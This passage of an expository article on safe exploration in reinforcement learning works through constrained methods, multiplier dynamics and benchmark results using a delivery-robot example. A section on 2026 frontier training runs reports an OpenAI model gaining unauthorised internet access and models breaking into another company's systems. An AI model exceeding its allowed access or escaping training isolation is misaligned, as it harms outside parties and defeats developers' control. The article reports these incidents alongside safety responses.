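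At the start of an episode, the agent chooses at random between the known policy and a new candidate, with odds that keep the expected cost within the limit. "Every policy" in the guarantee refers to this random choice as a whole, so the candidate alone may exceed the limit. For example, if the robot knows that CROWD is safe and has learned the risk of LEDGE accurately, it can toss a coin between them in every episode, even though LEDGE alone exceeds the limit of 0.01.

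Training with zero violation can still cause harm because the limit applies to an expected cost. This coin toss wrecks the robot about once in a hundred training runs. To rule out wrecks during training, designers would need both a guarantee for every episode and a constraint that forbids wrecks.

Li and colleagues also consider agents that know less. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can run that policy until it has measured the slack, and there is still no violation. If it doesn't know any safe policy, it has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a bound on the total excess. Müller and colleagues explain that some violation is then unavoidable because an agent that knows nothing about the costs can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

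## Why learning can be unsafe before it converges

An algorithm that converges to a safe policy can do harm before it converges, most obviously because the agent doesn't yet know which actions are dangerous. A robot that has never taken CHUTE can find out how bad it is only by taking it. But even an agent that knows where the danger is can keep running into it during training.

### Danger that the agent has to discover

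The more widely an agent can apply what it learns, the less harm it does while discovering dangers. If 100 robots share their data, they all learn of the danger from one wreck on CHUTE, but if each learns alone, CHUTE can destroy all 100. If the city has thirty such chutes and the robots must learn about each one separately, they may lose thirty robots even if they share their data.

Designers can give the agent some knowledge to start with. García and Fernández report that the winner of the helicopter contest at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and allowed only slight changes to the networks. The contest scored performance after the learning phase, so it did not directly reward entrants for avoiding crashes during learning.

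García and Fernández think a good start is not enough, because exploration can later take the agent to states that no demonstration covered. A robot that has been shown only CROWD and DETOUR has no data on CHUTE and may try it as soon as it explores. Designers can also transfer knowledge from an earlier task, but the agent may have crashed while learning that task.

### Random moves beside a cliff

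Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has an example in which the agent learns where the danger is but keeps falling into it. The agent walks across a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Stepping onto a cliff square has a reward of $-100$ and sends the agent back to the start. Every other step has a reward of $-1$. There is no discounting.

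Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both usually take the action that looks best, but make a random move 10% of the time. They differ only in how they update their estimates:

$$\text{Q-learning:} \quad Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$\text{SARSA:} \quad Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

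Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action from the next state onwards. SARSA uses $a_{t+1}$, the action that the agent really takes next, which is sometimes random. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs right along the edge and takes 13 steps. This is the best policy for an agent that makes no random moves, and such an agent never falls. During training, however, one random move in four goes down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares above the cliff. The chance that it falls somewhere along the edge is roughly

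$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22$$

SARSA's estimates include this risk. Random moves lower the expected return by about 2.5 points for each square along the edge, or about 25 points for all ten. The path along the top row takes 17 steps, so its extra length lowers the return by only 4 points compared with the edge path. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, SARSA learned the longer path through the upper part of the grid and averaged a reward of roughly $-25$ per episode during training. Q-learning averaged roughly $-50$, although it had learned the better policy. Zhong repeated the comparison in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and also found that SARSA keeps away from the cliff but takes more steps.

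SARSA avoids the edge only because a fall carries a 100-point penalty and the agent moves at random fairly often. A path one row above the edge takes two more steps, so it loses two more points. If fewer than about 0.8% of moves were random, the expected loss from falls along the edge would be less than two points, and SARSA would return to the edge. At 0.5%, it would fall in about one episode in eighty. Without the penalty for falling, SARSA would not learn to avoid the edge at any rate of random moves.

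The agent can also make fewer random moves as it learns. If their rate is $1/k$ in episode $k$, an agent on the edge path falls about $2.5/k$ times in that episode. The share of episodes with a fall then tends to zero, but the agent still falls about 17 times between episodes 10 and 10,000, and the total keeps growing slowly without limit. The usual proof that Q-learning converges even requires endless falls, because it assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the step off the cliff.

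### Penalties that start too small

The cliff walk has a fixed penalty for falling, which an agent may simply accept if the reward is high enough, as OpenAI noted in a blog post that VentureBeat (2019) quotes. Penalty methods charge the agent only for exceeding a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \rho\, \phi\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the penalty weight, and $\phi$ is zero for any policy within the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) points out that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally gives the right policy only as $\rho$ grows without bound.

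The delivery robot shows how this works. Suppose that it takes LEDGE in a share $x$ of runs and CROWD in the rest, with a limit of 0.01 falls per run. Its expected return is $9 + 0.8x$ and its violation is $v = 0.02x - 0.01$. With a squared penalty, the best share above one half satisfies

$$0.8 = 2\rho v \times 0.02, \qquad \text{so} \quad v = \frac{20}{\rho}$$

At any weight up to 2,000, the robot always takes LEDGE, just as it would with no limit. At a weight of 20,000, it still exceeds the limit by 0.001, and no finite weight brings the excess to zero. If training starts with a weight of 500 and doubles it every 100 episodes, the robot takes LEDGE in all of the first 300 episodes. Over all of training, it will have about four more falls than the limit allows, three of them in those 300 episodes.

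A penalty proportional to the excess can be exact at a finite weight. In this example, the best policy is the coin toss between LEDGE and CROWD for any weight above 40, and LEDGE every time for any weight below it. But, as with a fixed penalty, the designers need to know the fall rate to calculate this threshold. They could start with an enormous weight instead, but Belouadah and colleagues note that large weights amplify errors in the estimated gradient and can make the agent too cautious.

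### Multipliers that lag behind

Lagrangian methods adjust the price of cost automatically. After each episode, the multiplier changes in proportion to the violation, but never drops below zero:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\, v_k)$$

Suppose the robot chooses between LEDGE and CROWD, the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 1,500. LEDGE exceeds the limit by 0.01, so each LEDGE episode raises the multiplier by 15. CROWD is 0.01 below the limit, so each CROWD episode lowers the multiplier by 15. The robot prefers LEDGE while the multiplier is below 40.

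| Episode | Multiplier before | Route | Fall rate | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | LEDGE | 0.02 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | LEDGE | 0.02 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | LEDGE | 0.02 | 45 |
| 4 | 45 | CROWD | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | LEDGE | 0.02 | 45 |
| 6 | 45 | CROWD | 0 | 30 |

From then on, the robot alternates between the two policies forever. Its average fall rate tends to 0.01, exactly the limit, but every second policy has a fall rate of twice the limit. After 10,000 episodes, the robot has taken LEDGE 5,001 times. The total excess is about 50, but the cancelling total, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it, is only 0.02.

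The update rule explains why the cancelling total stays so small. Since the maximum can only raise the result, $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \eta v_k$. Adding this up over $K$ episodes, with $\lambda_1 = 0$, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^K v_k \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}$$

A proof that the multiplier stays bounded therefore also bounds the cancelling total. Here the multiplier never exceeds 45, so the cancelling total is at most 0.03. The inequality does not bound the total excess, which grows by 0.01 every two episodes.

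Changing the step size does not stop the alternation. With a step size of 150, the robot takes LEDGE 27 times before the multiplier passes 40, and then alternates between the two routes as before. With a step size of 15,000, it takes LEDGE once before the alternation begins. The two routes are equally good for the robot only when the multiplier is exactly 40, so only then could it choose between them at random.

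Most real agents change their policy gradually instead of switching routes at once, but this does not remove the swings either. If the robot slowly adjusts its share of LEDGE runs, with speeds $a$ and $b$ for the policy and the multiplier, then away from the limits on $x$ and $\lambda$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,(0.8 - 0.02\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,(0.02x - 0.01)$$

These are the equations of a frictionless oscillator. The multiplier rises as long as the fall rate is above the limit, so it peaks when the fall rate gets back to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the fall rate well below the limit before the multiplier can come down. As a result, $x$ and $\lambda$ circle around the point $x = 0.5$, $\lambda = 40$ without ever settling there.

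*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors. An older remedy, the PID multiplier, adds one term for the present violation and another for how fast it is changing. In the equations above, a term for the present violation acts like friction and makes the swings die out.

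The method by Belouadah and colleagues, called CSPO, adds such a term only when the policy is over the limit. The effective price becomes

$$\lambda + \alpha\, \frac{[v]_+}{\lVert \nabla v \rVert^2}$$

where $\nabla v$ measures how strongly the violation responds to a change in the policy's parameters, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the shortest step back to the limit. For a robot that always takes LEDGE, $v$ is 0.01 and $\nabla v$ is 0.02, so the shortest step reduces $x$ by $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$, which leads exactly to the coin toss. With $\alpha = 1$ the method would aim for the whole step, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ for 30% of it.

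But the agent is also trying to raise its return. The extra term adds 7.5 to the penalty with $\alpha = 0.3$ and about 21 with $\alpha = 0.85$. Both are below 40, so a robot whose multiplier starts at 0 will keep choosing LEDGE until the multiplier grows enough to make up the difference. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough update reduces the violation whenever the violation is above a threshold, but they give no guarantee below it.

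### Early cost estimates

The multiplier example assumes that the robot has access to its exact fall rate after each episode, but a real robot observes only whether it fell. If it updates the multiplier after every delivery, a delivery without a fall lowers the multiplier by 15, unless it is already 0, and a fall raises it by $1{,}500 \times 0.99 = 1{,}485$.

The robot now takes LEDGE until it falls, which happens after 50 deliveries on average. It (or its replacement) then takes CROWD about 97 times, until the multiplier drops below 40, and goes back to LEDGE. The long-run fall rate is about one in 147, which is below the limit, because the multiplier can't go below zero and so the many safe crossings don't build up credit against later falls. But about a third of the policies have a fall rate of twice the limit, and the robot switches from LEDGE to CROWD only after a fall.

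Averaging over more deliveries makes the estimate more accurate, but the robot has to keep crossing the ledge to collect the data. With a 2% fall rate, the chance of no falls in 50 crossings is 36%, so a robot on LEDGE can easily appear perfectly safe. To distinguish a 2% fall rate from a 1% rate by two standard errors, the robot needs about 800 crossings and will fall about 16 times.

Agents in larger environments usually estimate cost with a neural network. At the start, the network's estimates contain no information about which states are costly, and it then learns mainly from the states that the current policy visits. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that CSPO depends on accurate estimates of how cost responds to the policy, and that these may be noisy if costs are rare or change abruptly. The cost of falling from a ledge is both rare and abrupt, so estimates of how it responds to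 the policy may be noisy.

### Safety Gym and the measurement of training

For a long time, experiments on safe reinforcement learning mostly compared final policies. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued for more attention to what happens while the agent learns. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and built a set of simulated tasks, Safety Gym, to measure progress. They also proposed comparing agents by their average cost over all of training.

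A Safety Gym agent controls one of three robots (Point, Car or Doggo) in a cluttered space. It has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and it incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as running into the clutter. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues tested several constrained algorithms on these tasks. According to Belouadah and colleagues, such comparisons showed that simple methods can match or beat methods that need more computation because they solve a constrained problem at every update.

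Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks from a successor, Safety Gymnasium. In four of them a robot must navigate around unsafe areas, and in the other five a simulated body must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. They compared CSPO with eleven other methods, training each method five times. Each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs, and the cost limit was 25.

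The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lag on how many epochs the agent was over the limit and how long it took to get back below it. PPO-Lag combines a plain multiplier with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

| Task | Epochs to recover, PPO-Lag | Epochs to recover, CSPO | Epochs over the limit, PPO-Lag | Epochs over the limit, CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 3.1 | 112 | 66 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 3.7 | 83 | 104 |
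| CarGoal | 7.2 | 4.2 | 141 | 117 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 4.5 | 214 | 116 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 5.2 | 122 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 4.9 | 140 | 101 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 8.2 | 110 | 40 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 2.3 | 83 | 13 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 4.4 | 28 | 20 |

CSPO recovered faster on every task but did not always spend less time over the limit. On Ant, both methods spent about 122 epochs over it. Since CSPO's violations were much shorter, it must have had more of them. On PointButton, CSPO spent more epochs over the limit. Another baseline, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

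These results also show that a final average can hide violations. CSPO's average cost over the last 100 epochs was below 25 on all nine tasks, including Ant, where it was 24.5. Belouadah and colleagues measured the frequency of violations only after the first 30% of training. If the counts in the table cover the remaining 350 epochs, the Ant agent was over the limit in about 35% of them. This measure excludes the first 3 million steps, when the agent has learned least about the dangers and the multiplier may still be too low.

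The penalty method IPO had a final average cost over the limit on eight of the nine tasks. Its penalty becomes infinite as a policy approaches the limit from below, so it has to start from a policy that already satisfies the limit. EPO, which uses an adaptive penalty, had final costs between 11 and 19 on the five speed-limit tasks, far below the limit, and received less reward than CSPO on four of them.

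### Multipliers that anticipate disturbances

Zhang and colleagues redesigned the multiplier itself, using a technique from control engineering called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method estimates everything that changes the cost apart from the multiplier, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and gradually drops to the limit. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is

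$$r(t) = d + (c_0 - d)(1 + \kappa t)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

where $c_0$ is the initial cost and $\kappa$ sets the speed. For example, with an initial cost of 75, a limit of 25 and $\kappa = 0.1$, the target is about 62 at time 10 and 27 at time 50.

The method therefore allows violations early in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that forcing the cost down immediately makes the multiplier overshoot, which leads to sharp cost spikes and repeated violations later. Their experiments support this. In one test with PPO, the cost exceeded the limit for 33% of training with the full method, compared with 65% without the gradual target.

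The plain, PID and ADRC multipliers were each combined with four learning algorithms. The table gives the percentage of training in which each combination violated the limit in two tasks, one where a car pushes an object and one where a racing car has to reach a goal.

| Learning algorithm | CarPush: plain | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
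|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every comparison, although for DDPG and TD3 it improved the rate on RacecarGoal by only a few points. The results also vary a lot between training runs. The 47% for PPO on RacecarGoal has a spread of 22 points, and the 81% for the plain multiplier has a spread of 19 points.

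Zhang and colleagues report a reduction in violations of up to 74%, but even the best entry in their table is over the limit for 29% of training. The swings can also continue after performance levels off. On a swimming task, the final policies trained with ADRC still violated the limit 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% with PID.

### Training in a simulator

None of these violations hurt anybody, because all the robots were simulated. A simulated robot can fall off the ledge a thousand times without damage, so designers can tolerate unsafe learning and deploy only the final policy. Ray and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers trained most agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal. If the simulator is faithful, safe convergence is enough, provided that the designers check the final policy and deploy it without further learning.

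The reply depends on how accurate the simulator is. Suppose the simulated robot falls from LEDGE in 0.5% of runs and the real one in 2%. In the simulator, LEDGE meets the 1% limit, so training correctly settles on it. The real robot then has a 2% chance of falling on each delivery, twice the limit, even though the training algorithm made no mistake. If the robot keeps learning in order to correct the error, it is exploring in the real world again.

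Ray and colleagues expected simulators to fall short, especially in tasks that involve people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate. They predicted that developers would therefore move more training into the real world. Zhang and colleagues list tests on real robots and other safety-critical systems as future work.

A simulator must also keep the agent's actions inside it. A simulated robot cannot leave its grid, but an AI system that writes and runs programs works on real computers even during training. If its isolation fails, its actions can affect systems outside the training environment.

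### Training runs of frontier models in 2026

During a training run in September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on October 1, after tightening security, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) traces a July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, to a problem that began in training two months earlier. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally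 with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal extends this idea to models that exist only during training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

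## What it takes to be safe at every step of learning

Every-step safety is the strongest of the five guarantees, a violation $v_k$ of at most zero in every episode. Researchers usually prove it with high probability:

$$\Pr(v_k \le 0 \text{ for every } k) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small chance of failure that covers all of training. To meet this condition, an agent has to know something about a danger before it runs into it. The methods differ mainly in what kind of knowledge they assume.

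### Two cities that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot finds a fifth route, TUNNEL. In one city, TUNNEL always returns 12, which is more than the average return of any other route. In a second city, identical in every other way, TUNNEL always wrecks the robot.

Until the robot enters TUNNEL, everything it can observe has the same probabilities in both cities. Any learning algorithm therefore has the same chance $q$ of ever entering TUNNEL in either city. Keeping the robot from being wrecked requires $q$ to be at most $\delta$, so the robot will almost never discover the better route in the harmless city. More data on the other four routes would not help. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* and *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) both note that safe exploration is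 impossible without prior assumptions.

A limit on expected cost allows a little more exploration. If the limit is 0.01 and a wreck costs 1, the robot can take TUNNEL in 1% of episodes and CROWD in the rest. Its expected cost is then at most 0.01 in either city, and it will first try TUNNEL after about 100 deliveries on average. But the robot has to know in advance that CROWD is harmless and that TUNNEL can't do anything worse than wreck it.

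### Limiting the damage of a mistake

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) make mistakes less harmful instead of trying to prevent them all. They train a robot arm in simulation and then let it adapt to a new environment, where it may do badly at first. The limit on the arm's torque (turning force) starts low and rises as the arm becomes more reliable. They aim to keep the expected damage below a limit $D$ at every step of the optimization, not just at the end.

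The designers first specify a safety constraint, such as a maximum tilt for a cup that the arm is holding. Held and colleagues assume that the arm can do damage $d$ only while it violates this constraint. Let $p_u$ be the unsafety rate, the share of time steps with a violation, and let $d_{\max}$ be the most damage that a violation can cause. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = p_u\,\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{violation}] + (1-p_u) \times 0 \;\le\; p_u\, d_{\max}$$

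They also assume that the maximum damage is proportional to the torque limit $T$. In suitable units, $d_{\max} = T$, so the expected damage stays within its limit $D$ if $p_u T \le D$.

The first torque limit is below $D$, so this condition holds even if the arm violates the constraint all the time. In each iteration, the arm performs a batch of runs, and the algorithm measures $p_u$ and updates the policy. The measured rate belongs to the old policy and the old torque limit. The algorithm therefore adds two allowances before it sets the new torque limit:

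$$p_u' = p_u + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2, \qquad T = \frac{D}{p_u'}$$

The allowance $\Delta_1$ covers the change in the torque limit and is the probability that the policy selects a torque above the old limit, since a higher limit affects only those actions. $\Delta_2$ covers the policy update. The learning method, TRPO, restricts how much the action probabilities can change in one update. With the setting Held and colleagues use for adaptation, about 13% of actions can change, and they count every changed action as a possible violation.

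Suppose the damage limit is 1, the arm violates the constraint in 9% of time steps, and the allowances are 0.03 and 0.13. The predicted unsafety rate is $0.09 + 0.03 + 0.13 = 0.25$, so the new torque limit is $1/0.25 = 4$. Without the allowances, the torque limit would be about 11, and if the unsafety rate then rose to 0.25, the bound on expected damage would be 2.8.

In the test task, an arm of a PR2 research robot had to swirl a cup without tilting it. In a simulation with much lighter parts than in training, the method kept $p_u T$ below its limit of 0.5 in five runs, while a fixed torque limit of 3 newton metres far exceeded it in the early iterations. Leaving out either allowance made the method exceed the limit. The full method also exceeded its limit in some trials with small batches of runs, which give only a rough estimate of $p_u$. This caution makes the method slow, because the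 torque limit could rise by at most 5% per iteration, so going from 0.1 to 3 newton metres takes at least 70 iterations.

In three runs on a real PR2, $p_u T$ stayed below the limit $D = 1.3$. Friction forced the torque limit to start at 1.8, although the algorithm requires it to start below $D$, so the bound held at the start only if $p_u$ was at most 0.72. Because $p_u T$ is not a direct measurement of damage, Held and colleagues also filled the cup with almonds. In about eight minutes, the arm spilled 7.8 almonds on average, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

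The bound depends on the assumption that damage is proportional to torque. Suppose damage instead grows with the square of the torque, and the two formulas agree at a torque of 1. At a torque of 4, a violation can do 16 units of damage, so the bound on expected damage is $0.25 \times 16 = 4$, four times the limit. Held and colleagues note that designers can use another formula, and the squared formula would lower the torque limit to 2. But designers have to know the right formula beforehand. Low torque can even be dangerous, for example if the arm is too weak to hold up its load.

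They also calculate the allowances assuming the arm will visit the same states as in the previous iteration. If 13% of actions change, almost every run of 200 steps contains a changed action. If one such action can tip the cup and the cup stays tipped, the unsafety rate could rise from 0 to nearly 1, even though the algorithm predicts 0.13. Small updates make this less likely but don't rule it out.

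Held and colleagues write that earlier constrained methods guarantee their constraints only at the optimal solution. This is true of the variance method by Tamar and colleagues, whose theorem covers only the end of training, but it is misleading about the method by Moldovan and Abbeel. Their agent replans before every step, so each "optimal solution" is only the plan for the next step. The constraint therefore applies throughout exploration, though separately to each plan.

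### Danger that changes gradually

If danger changes gradually from place to place, an agent can infer that a state is safe before it enters that state. SafeMDP, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, is for an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value, which must be at least $h$. The designers supply a few states that they know to be safe, and a constant $L$, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. If $l(s)$ is a lower bound on the value at $s$, the agent can classify a state $s'$ as safe when

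$$l(s) - L \times \text{distance}(s, s') \ge h$$

Suppose the robot is exploring a ledge, and the safety value is the firmness of the ground, which must be at least 2. The firmness is at least 4 where the robot stands and changes by at most 1 per metre, so everything within two metres is safe. The robot walks two metres towards the edge and finds a firmness of at least 3 there, so it can go one metre further. The robot's steps get shorter as the firmness approaches 2.

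SafeMDP gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with the distance from earlier measurements. It keeps only the states it classifies as safe that the agent can reach and return from. It then sends the agent to the most uncertain state where a good measurement could enlarge the safe set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has found every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

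This leaves some safe places unexplored. The agent never finds firm ground on the far side of a soft strip. On a grid of one-metre squares, it also stops as soon as the firmness falls below 3, because the next square's firmness could be below 2.

The SafeMDP theorem requires a lower bound hundreds of standard deviations below the estimate, but the Mars experiment used a bound about 1.4 standard deviations below it, going by the printed formula, and settings tuned to the terrain. A bound that close is meant to make each iteration safe separately, not all 525 together. If each iteration had an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of completing all 525 without one would be about 0.5%. The rover made no unsafe move, but the theorem did not guarantee that.

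Nothing warns the robot if $L$ is wrong. If a crack in the ledge makes the firmness drop from 4 to 0 within a metre, the robot will classify the crack as safe and walk into it.

### A model with error bounds

Berkenkamp and colleagues instead assume that the agent has a rough model of how it moves, with a bound on the model's error that holds everywhere with high probability. They define safety as the ability to recover. A self-driving car, for instance, should always be able to get back to driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. They look for a region of attraction, a set of states where the current policy keeps the system inside the set and eventually returns it to the goal.

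To find such a region, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If $v$ decreases at every step from every state with $v \le c$, the system can't leave that set. Suppose that the robot is walking along the ledge and $v$ is its distance $x$ in centimetres from the middle of the path. The model predicts that the policy halves this distance at every step. The prediction may be wrong by up to $0.05x^2$, because most of the data come from the middle. The distance is certain to shrink if

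$$0.5x + 0.05x^2 < x, \qquad \text{that is, if } x < 10$$

If new data halve the possible error, the safe strip extends to 20 centimetres on either side. To collect such data, the robot can try any action that keeps it inside the strip even in the worst case, and the policy then brings it back. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an agent exploring this way never leaves the true region of attraction. They assume that the system involves no chance and changes gradually, and that designers start with a policy that is safe near the goal.

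They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling. The initial model assumed too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and the policy performed much better, and the pendulum never fell.

The practical version uses an error bound of two standard deviations, because the theoretical bound is too conservative to learn quickly. The guarantee then holds for each state individually, not for all states at once. The method also checks the states on a grid. As in reachability analysis, this is practical only for systems with few variables, such as the pendulum, which has two.

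### A safe policy to start from

In *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), the agent doesn't know how the environment works, but it knows a safe baseline policy, whose expected cost $\bar C_b$ is below the limit $\bar C$. It runs the baseline in the first episodes, then solves a linear program before each later episode to choose a new policy.

The program uses optimistic estimates of the reward and of the environment's behaviour, which encourage the agent to explore. For cost it uses a pessimistic estimate:

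$$\bar c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{L'}{n(s,a)}} + H\,\bar\beta(s,a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average cost observed so far, $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $\bar\beta$ measures the uncertainty about the next state. The factor $L'$ grows logarithmically with the size of the problem and the length of training. With high probability, every policy's true expected cost is below its pessimistic cost, so any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit is safe.

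The guarantee of zero violation makes learning slower. The linear-program methods by Efroni and colleagues need no baseline, but they exceed the limit during training. DOPE's bound on lost reward is larger than theirs by a factor of about $H/(\bar C - \bar C_b)$, which is 20 when $H$ is 10 steps and the slack $\bar C - \bar C_b$ is 0.5. The average lost reward shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so DOPE needs 400 times as many episodes to reach the same bound.

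The problem is worse when harms are rare. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.01 wrecks per run, CROWD is its known safe baseline, and it plans a million deliveries with $\delta = 0.05$. Then $L'$ is about 40. Even if no delivery through the square causes a wreck, the pessimistic cost of CROWD stays above 0.01 until the robot has made about 400,000 such deliveries. Until then, no policy passes the test, and the robot can only repeat the baseline.

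Bura and colleagues found a similar problem when they implemented an earlier algorithm with the same safety guarantee. It was so pessimistic that it kept using the baseline for long periods, and DOPE easily outperformed it in simulations. But if the baseline isn't safe, DOPE exceeds the limit from the first episode.

### Small steps from a safe policy

A policy that differs only slightly from a safe one should be nearly as safe. Suppose that in every state the old and new policies can be matched so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\eta$. Over $H$ steps, the chance that they ever differ is at most $H\eta$. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, then

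$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) + H\eta\, C_{\max}$$

With 10 steps, a maximum cost of 10 and a slack of 1, the agent can safely change 1% of its choices in each state. But this one update may use up all the slack.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea with finer estimates. Before each update, the algorithm uses recent runs to estimate how the return and the cost would change. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated return among those close to the current policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exact update takes too much computation, so the practical version of CPO uses linear approximations and may break the limit during training.

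Their own algorithm, RL-SGF, adds a safety margin for the error of the linear approximation. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $V(\theta)$ its violation, so that the policy is safe if $V(\theta) \le 0$. A change $\Delta$ in the parameters must satisfy

$$\alpha h V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top \Delta + \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2h} \le 0$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy may approach the limit. If the slope of $V$ changes slowly enough, the true violation after the update is at most $V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top \Delta + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(2h)$. Combining the two inequalities gives

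$$V(\theta + \Delta) \le (1 - \alpha h)\, V(\theta)$$

A safe policy therefore stays safe as long as $\alpha h$ is below 1. In the first test by Mestres and colleagues, $\alpha h$ is 0.5, so an update can use up at most half of the remaining slack. (The lemma in the paper asks only that $V$ itself change at a limited rate, but the argument needs this of its slope.)

The experiments compared RL-SGF with CPO and a Lagrangian method on two simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The point robot moves directly in any direction, while the wheeled robot has to steer. The Lagrangian method started with a multiplier of either 0 or 4.

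| Method | Point robot: safe policies | Point robot: final return | Wheeled robot: safe policies | Wheeled robot: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Multiplier from 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

CPO and RL-SGF were safe throughout almost all of training, and the safer methods did not generally earn less reward. On the wheeled robot, both methods started from random policies that were usually unsafe, but they recovered quickly. This comparison used a simplified version of CPO that measures how close two policies are by the plain distance between their parameters.

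One weakness of the percentages as evidence of safety is that a policy counts as safe based on an estimate from 100 episodes for the point robot and 200 for the wheeled one. By the paper's formula, a 90% guarantee for a single small update of the point robot would take more than two million episodes when the slack is 0.1. But there were no violations with 400 episodes per policy, so Mestres and colleagues suspect their bounds are too conservative for this task.

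The constraint is also lenient. According to Mestres and colleagues, a policy that meets it avoids collisions with probability above $1 - \beta T$, where $T = 50$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is a design parameter. The point robot uses $\beta = 0.01$, which guarantees only a better than 50% chance of a run without collisions. The wheeled robot uses $\beta = 0.05$, which makes the bound negative, so it provides no guarantee.

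### Filters that replace unsafe actions

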